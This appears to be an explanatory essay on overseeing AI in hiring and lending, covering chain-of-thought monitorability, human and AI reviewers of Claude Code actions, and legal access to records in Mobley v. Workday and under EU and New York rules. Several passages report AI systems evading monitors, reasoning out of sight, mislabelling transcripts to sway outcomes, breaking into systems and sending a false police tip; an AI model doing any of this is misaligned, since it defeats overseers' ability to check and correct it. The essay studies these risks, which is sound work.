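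*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, examines how fragile oversight is. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four "surfaces" on which people can observe a system: its internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world and its messages to other agents.

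Today's agents store their memories and talk to each other in text, but future ones might use lists of numbers instead. When the recruiting agent that searches passes its findings to the one that ranks, the officer might then be unable to read them. Agents might also keep learning between jobs, and the officer could then replay a decision only if the company had saved a copy of the model at the time.

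AISI said in May that existing techniques "largely work well" for the systems of the time. Taylor, speaking personally, called current oversight "pretty decent" and wrote that people can usually catch an AI system that deliberately does something bad, but that problems a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find. A recruiting agent's preference for one kind of career history may well be a problem of that sort, so the officer has less reason to be reassured than a developer looking for sabotage.

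The experts disagreed about several things that affect how long this will last. Some thought developers would switch to models that reason internally instead of in text, which would remove the most useful part of the trace, and others doubted it. They also disagreed about whether it is enough to watch a system's actions and block or undo the suspicious ones. Taylor's summary of the report describes watching actions alone as a minimum that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. That probably isn't enough for hiring, because a search for people with ten unbroken years of work looks ordinary unless someone checks how many women are in the results.

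There was also no agreement on whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave show how it would behave in real use, or on whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning would stay open outside training. If it is open only in situations like those used in training, a company may still get unreliable explanations in its ordinary work.

By December the evidence had become less favourable. AISI's follow-up, by Taylor and colleagues, measured, among other things, how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved ones that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at avoiding monitors when testers asked them to try. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will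 reverse by itself.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a group at OpenAI that included Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, studied what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some design changes also improved this ability. Control over the reasoning text can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

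This is awkward because the causes are mostly the ordinary methods of improving models. OpenAI says it didn't set out to make Astra write down less of its reasoning than earlier models (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). It released Astra despite what OpenAI's Micah Carroll, quoted in The Stack, calls "an important decrease in monitorability." Carroll also urges companies to agree on shared limits so that they don't compete by giving up more monitorability.

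The loss may be smaller for the recruiting agent than these findings suggest. METR's experiments showed that models had to write out their reasoning when a clue was hard to use, and AISI's maths results suggest that fewer tasks will require this in future. Choosing search terms for an operations manager probably never required it, so even before Astra the officer could not count on finding the real reason for the ten-year requirement in the reasoning text. The company can record the requirement itself more reliably, because the agent has to send it to the database in words the database can process, and the company can log it there without the model's help.

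## How much of this people can review

A log of the agent's search terms helps only if somebody reads it, and there may be far too much to read. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide 10,000 applications a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each gets through 240 in an eight-hour day, or 2.4% of them. The lender would need 42 reviewers to review every application, and they could still miss a bias that affected people every day.

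### Reading cases and counting them

Suppose applicants belong to two equally large groups, and the model approves about half of all applicants. Belonging to one group lowers a person's chance of approval by 3.7 percentage points, the size of the gap by religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model then refuses about 185 people a day whom it would have approved if they had belonged to the other group. Four or five of them will be among the reviewer's 240 cases. Most will be borderline applicants, whose refusals are easy to defend, and the stated reasons probably won't mention the group. The reviewer could read each file carefully and still agree with every one of these refusals.

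The reviewer could count approvals in each group instead. But with 120 people per group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 6 points in about a third of samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *g* at the usual 5% threshold, the reviewer needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *g*²

people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. With rates near one half and a gap of 0.037, *n* is about 2,900. Reading that many files from both groups would take 24 working days. The lender's database holds 5,000 decisions per group after one day, and a computer can count them in seconds. Somebody then has to check whether differences in the risk of default explain the gap, as researchers did with the police stops.

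An employer with 2,500 applicants a year would need more than two years to collect enough decisions. The paired test, which reruns each file with one fact changed, would need only about 800 files if 14% of the answers change.

Counting won't reveal a mistake that affects both groups equally, or whether the model misread one applicant's diploma. Anyone who read the output for the ceiling-lift contract at the Department of Veterans Affairs could see that the model had no information about the contract, but that error would have been invisible in a total. An institution therefore still needs people to read files, especially when someone appeals, but it shouldn't expect them to notice a small bias.

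### Reviewers who see biased advice

Reviewers usually see the machine's recommendation along with the file. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects hiring by asking 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Each scenario offered five résumés: two from white men, two equally good ones from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one from someone plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group.

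The recommendations came from a simulated AI system. Its "moderate" bias copied the racial preferences of real language models, and its "severe" bias recommended only one group. These are the estimates for high-status jobs, from an analysis of 1,526 scenarios across all jobs:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
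| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The recommendations often swayed even those who rated them as poor. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

Participants in this experiment were free to overrule the system, but nothing they saw gave them a reason to. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation was a sensible way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. Each participant also saw only one scenario with moderate bias and one with severe bias, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

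Professionals who knew about a bias did no better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had more than 500 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that measured trustworthiness. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

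Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third saw advice from a fair model, and a third saw advice from a generic model. The researchers warned the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid all participants partly according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

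The warning didn't make people more sceptical. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Random choices would match the advice half the time, so the advice had a weak influence, but it still reversed the gender gap. The professionals favoured women without AI, men with the generic model's advice, and neither with the fair model's advice. They still preferred German applicants when they had the fair model's advice.

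The influence was probably weaker because these applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing. In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer's point of view and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair if oversight means deciding one case at a time. But the researchers found the bias easily by adding up the choices of hundreds of people, which none of the participants could do.

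### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person checking individual decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other official documents on the subject. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials be free to overrule the machine, and others demand "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

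Green argued that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice, and when they overrule a system, they often make things worse. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

He also argued that a human reviewer can make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and then take the blame for it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by their facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, but the chief and the vendors had made the decisions that gave them the system.

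Green also cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court upheld a man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it.

Some later researchers accept much of this criticism but try to work out when oversight succeeds. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes judging oversight by how much it reduces risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (being able to find out what they need to know), self-control (being able to act on their own judgment) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Wilson and colleagues' participants could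 change the outcome but had no way of knowing that the advice was biased. Some of the European professionals had been told about the bias but shared the model's preferences.

Green himself mentions that staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He also thinks it may help if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. People would monitor most decisions from a distance and step into individual ones when the value is above a certain level or the person affected is vulnerable.

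The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green wants agencies to show that their particular form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a single decision as it happens, so his evidence doesn't count against testing thousands of decisions at once. Better reviewers wouldn't answer his objection about blame, but an institution could partly answer it by holding whoever chose the system responsible for its overall results.

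### Approving an agent's actions

Having an agent ask for permission before each action sounds like very strict oversight. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove people had stopped reading them.

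In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files the command might delete. Still, a company that counted approvals as evidence of review would have been badly misled.

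Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They make one decision about a plan before the work starts, while approving actions individually may require hundreds of decisions during it. If the recruiting agent had shown the hiring manager its search criteria first, she could have questioned the requirement for ten unbroken years of work.

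Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that newer users check each action in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

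Fewer approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean less oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" 200 times without reading has less control over an agent than someone who skips the requests, follows the work and stops it twice. But the interruption figures don't prove that users were watching closely. An agent that never stops to ask gives people more chances to interrupt it, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Interrupting also requires somebody to be there, and there may be nobody watching a recruiting agent that runs overnight.

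### Losing the skill to check

The testers became less careful within a few hours at most. Over months, people who leave work to a machine might also forget how to do it well, and then have trouble recognising its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors had routinely used AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the period of routine AI use and in 22.4% after it.

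The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, might explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset, though he still considered the result a signal.

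A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Individual doctors' rates changed much more. One fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, which supports the point about chance.

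The trial could have missed a small loss. By the formula above, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 examinations in each phase. The researchers planned for 688 per phase from experienced doctors and 688 from inexperienced ones, which is enough only if the two groups are combined. For all 13 doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 4 points.

In both studies, the doctors still examined patients themselves while the AI pointed things out. A recruiter who only approves shortlists may stop reading résumés, and neither study tested anything like that. An employer could have recruiters rank some files each month without seeing the model's answers. This would keep them in practice and produce human decisions to compare with the model's.

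### Giving the reading to another model

Another model can read everything, and Claude Code now uses one to check the agent's riskier actions before they happen. This reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had tried on the testers, and it did equally well early and late in a session. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Asking the testers to approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

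Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might have persuaded it to make a bad decision. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

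Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At those rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless ones. A person who spent two minutes on each action could check those 48 in under two hours, while checking all 10,000 would take about 42 working days.

Breast screening offers some evidence that this kind of help can work. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and no more cancers than usual appeared between screenings. The researchers could use those later cancers to count what the screening had missed, but an employer has no similar way to count its mistakes among the applicants it rejects.

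An AI reviewer that judges one trace at a time can miss a small bias, as a person can, because each decision looks reasonable. It would be more useful if it also filled in a standard form for every trace, recording the search terms, each requirement and whom it excluded. Few companies could pay people to fill in these forms for every run. The compliance officer could then count the forms, as researchers counted the police stop forms.

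The officer would have to trust that the reviewer recorded the facts correctly and did not share the agent's biases, which it might if the two models had similar training. Most of the models in the search for unverbalized biases favoured women when hiring, so a second model might not flag the same bias in the first. In high-stakes simulations, Anthropic has also seen AI agents mislabel transcripts to influence what happened later.

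Most of the figures for Claude Code's reviewer come from Anthropic, which sells it. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the reviewer is better than asking people to approve everything. But he points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

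The officer can check some of this by hand. If they read 240 randomly chosen traces that the reviewer passed and find nothing wrong, the share of bad ones is probably below 1.25%. That could still mean up to 125 bad traces in every 10,000, and the check covers only problems that a person can recognise in a single trace.

Planting traces with known faults measures more directly what the reviewer misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did something similar for Anthropic with invented attacks. It shared some of them so that Anthropic could improve the reviewer, and withheld others for a second test. On the withheld attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Anthropic had never seen these attacks, so it couldn't have tuned the reviewer to them. For the same reason, an officer who rents a reviewer should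 keep the planted traces secret from the vendor.

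## Who must keep the records and who may see them

An officer can count decisions or plant faulty traces only if someone has kept the records and will hand them over. Several people might want to examine the same hiring system, and each starts with only part of what they need.

| Who | What they usually have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Employer using the system | Applications, outputs and final decisions | The model and its training data |
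| Vendor | The model, its code and its test results | The right to use its customers' files |
| Regulator | Legal power to demand records | Knowledge of who uses which system |
| Court | Whatever the two sides can obtain | Confidential legal work, and anything nobody kept |
| Outside researcher | Public information and test applications | Real applications and their outcomes |
| Rejected applicant | Her own application and a letter | Everyone else's file |

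The office administrator has the strongest reason to ask questions but the least information. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to make storing the files compulsory, but that would help her only if she or someone acting for her also had a right to see them.

### What applicants could get from Workday

The main American test of that right is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruiting software to employers. They received more than 356 million applications through it in 2024, according to the plaintiffs' figures in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers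 in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. His résumé lists Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that changed models' decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

Mobley sued in February 2023. American courts make each side hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery, but the plaintiff usually has to show first that the complaint states a valid claim. Mobley's first complaint failed, so he had to write another. In July 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered Workday to list the employers that had used its AI to screen applicants. A rejected applicant would have had little chance of identifying those employers alone.

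The plaintiffs wanted more useful records, namely the data, code and results from Workday's own tests for bias. In May 2026 another judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential, protected all three because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Lin upheld the ruling in June, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers.

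The plaintiffs also wanted the applications that employers had received through Workday. But under Workday's contracts, each employer owns its applicants' data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and Beeler found that Workday had no right to demand the data from employers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that some of the organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement.

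The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's government filings on the demographics of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The filings are fairly weak evidence, since a count of employees gives little information about the applicants whom the software ranked low. They also include the type of report the EEOC has proposed to abolish.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the part of the case about age. Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that for the overwhelming majority there was no evidence that its AI had scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert hadn't analysed age, because the discovery data didn't include ages.

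Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. The second group is a poor control because people mostly join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison needs the rejection rates for everyone who applied, and employers hold most of the records needed to calculate them.

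The court will hear these arguments in March 2027. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers decide whom to reject. Its tools may well be fair, but after almost four years of litigation, the applicants still don't have the evidence that would show whether they are.

### Disparities without a federal enforcer

A government agency can often get more access to records. The EEOC, for example, can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, before anybody sues. In an earlier filing in the Workday case, the EEOC cited its guidance on checking hiring software for adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That guidance has since been taken down, and the April 2025 executive order directed the agency to move away from disparate impact claims.

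The order should make little difference to a case like iTutorGroup, where the EEOC alleged that the company had deliberately set age limits. It matters much more for the recruiting agent whose search found a much larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women. That search never mentioned sex, so a complaint would probably have to rely on disparate impact. The compliance officer can measure the gap exactly, but an agency that won't bring disparate-impact cases has little reason to ask for the figures.

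Private plaintiffs and states can still act. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). But an applicant in a state without strong rules would need a lawyer willing to work for years on a case like Mobley's.

### New York's published audits

New York City tried to avoid lawsuits by making employers publish the results of bias audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool.

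The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5. Regulators have often treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't require any particular ratio.

An audit may combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each receive 1,000 applications from white applicants and 1,000 from Black applicants. Nine select 20% of both groups, and the tenth selects 20% of white applicants but only 10% of Black applicants. The combined selection rate is 20% for white applicants and 19% for Black applicants, so the published ratio is 0.95, even though the tenth employer's ratio is 0.5.

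In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and found that only 18 (4.6%) had published audits and 13 had published notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools. An employer can also decide that its tool falls outside the law because a person makes the real decision. This is a large gap in the law, since people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment copied a moderately biased system almost exactly.

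The state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). An inspector who checks only employers' websites will therefore mostly catch employers that partly comply.

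Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The agency could start with the vendors, since it could use their customer lists to identify which employers to check.

### Europe's rules on logs and reviewers

The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further. It classes uses such as analysing CVs and assessing loan applications as "high-risk". Vendors must design systems for these uses to record events automatically, and both vendors and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and the design must let those people override or stop it. Regulators will be able to demand the documentation and training data, and in some circumstances the source code.

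Most of this isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties a few days before they were due to start. The duties for hiring and credit now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them later, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a screening model in November 2027 and use it for years without these logs, as long as nobody substantially modifies it. A vendor might delay an improvement to keep the exemption.

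The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and that chapter seems to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

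Even when the logging rules apply, an employer could probably comply with them and still be unable to rerun the office administrator's case. The Act describes the purpose of the logs in general terms and doesn't require employers to save every complete request to a language model.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Europeans already have a narrower right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). When she asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet withheld some of the answer as a trade secret.

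The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because she might not understand it. The Court suggested telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

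That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual test, which a company can run even if it can't state its model's principles. She still has to trust the company to choose informative changes, and the answer covers only her own file. She would need other people's results to discover whether the model gives lower scores to everyone of her ethnicity.

The ruling also offers a sensible way to handle trade secrets. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The company doesn't have to publish its formula. This arrangement depends on a judge or regulator who can understand the formula or pay for someone who can.

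### When the full record explains too little

A right to see an AI system's records is less useful if they don't show why the system acted. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. It cites several incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

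In discrimination law, for example, a disparate treatment claim depends on the reason for a decision, and courts usually infer reasons from emails, testimony and notes. When an agent makes the decision, its reasoning text is the closest thing to those notes. That text already omits some influences, and AISI and OpenAI expect it to become less informative. So a court could obtain a complete trace and still be unable to tell whether an applicant's race affected her ranking.

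Some accountability is still possible without reading a model's reasons. Judge McMahon held the government responsible for the ChatGPT answers that officials had adopted. A court can also judge a system by its results, as courts do in disparate impact cases. If reasons become harder to read, people will have to rely more on results, but the federal government is giving up on disparate impact.

### What it costs to keep the files

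Storing the records is cheap. If each application's record takes up 100 kilobytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping all 356 million of Workday's applications from 2024 would take about 36,000 gigabytes and cost about $700 a month. Agents' traces could be a hundred times larger, but even $70,000 a month is small for a company with thousands of business customers. Keeping old models in working order, protecting the files and answering requests for them would probably cost much more than storage.

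Privacy is a stronger objection. The office administrator's file contains her work history and address, and auditors may need her race as well. Somebody could steal those details or use them for another purpose. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but her name may have influenced the model, so an investigator needs the original name to rerun her case.

The new EU law is meant to balance these interests. According to Orrick, it lets more companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and with limits on access and sharing. Companies must also delete the data promptly, which protects applicants from leaks but could destroy the evidence before an applicant complains.

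Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many disputes. American employers generally have to keep applications for a year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. California requires four years for data from automated hiring systems. That seems more realistic, since Beeler's ruling came more than three years after Mobley sued. The plaintiffs in that case said Workday hadn't kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024. A company could store the sensitive details separately for those four years and release them only to an auditor or a court.

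### When it pays not to look

Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 20% chance that its model discriminates illegally, and that past applicants could then win $10 million. If nobody has tested the model, a lawsuit might succeed 5% of the time, but if the plaintiffs can show the court a damning test result, it might succeed half the time. The vendor's expected loss is

0.2 × 0.05 × $10 million = $100,000 without a test, and

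0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million = $1 million with one.

Testing would let the vendor fix the model and avoid future claims, but it would also add $900,000 to the expected cost of past claims. A purely self-interested vendor might decide not to test.

Privilege removes that penalty, which is the best argument for Beeler's ruling. A vendor that can keep its results confidential has more reason to look for bias and correct it. But the public can't tell whether it has done so. Workday told customers in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, and Beeler held that this statement didn't oblige the company to reveal the results.

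Lawyers are already advising companies to copy the arrangement. Houston Harbaugh calls the ruling a "roadmap" and recommends that lawyers select the test data from the start and keep these tests separate from any that a regulator requires. Favro's *AI Governance* suggests contracts that limit a vendor's right to obtain its customers' data. A company that follows both recommendations may test more thoroughly but leave applicants with less evidence.

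Companies can also avoid learning about a bias by never collecting the data that would reveal it. Even the iTutorGroup decree's ban on asking for a date of birth makes it harder for an auditor to compare older and younger applicants, unless the company asks for age on a separate form.

Compulsory testing would deal with the incentive more directly, because a company couldn't protect itself by staying ignorant. Tests that a company runs for a regulator are also harder to keep privileged. The EU's amendment lets companies look for bias but doesn't require them to, and New York requires an audit but leaves employers considerable room to decide whether the law covers them. California's rules take a middle course by letting courts consider whether a company tested for bias and what it did about the results. Under the reasoning in Beeler's ruling, a company that relies on good results in its defence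 would risk having to show the other side the underlying data.
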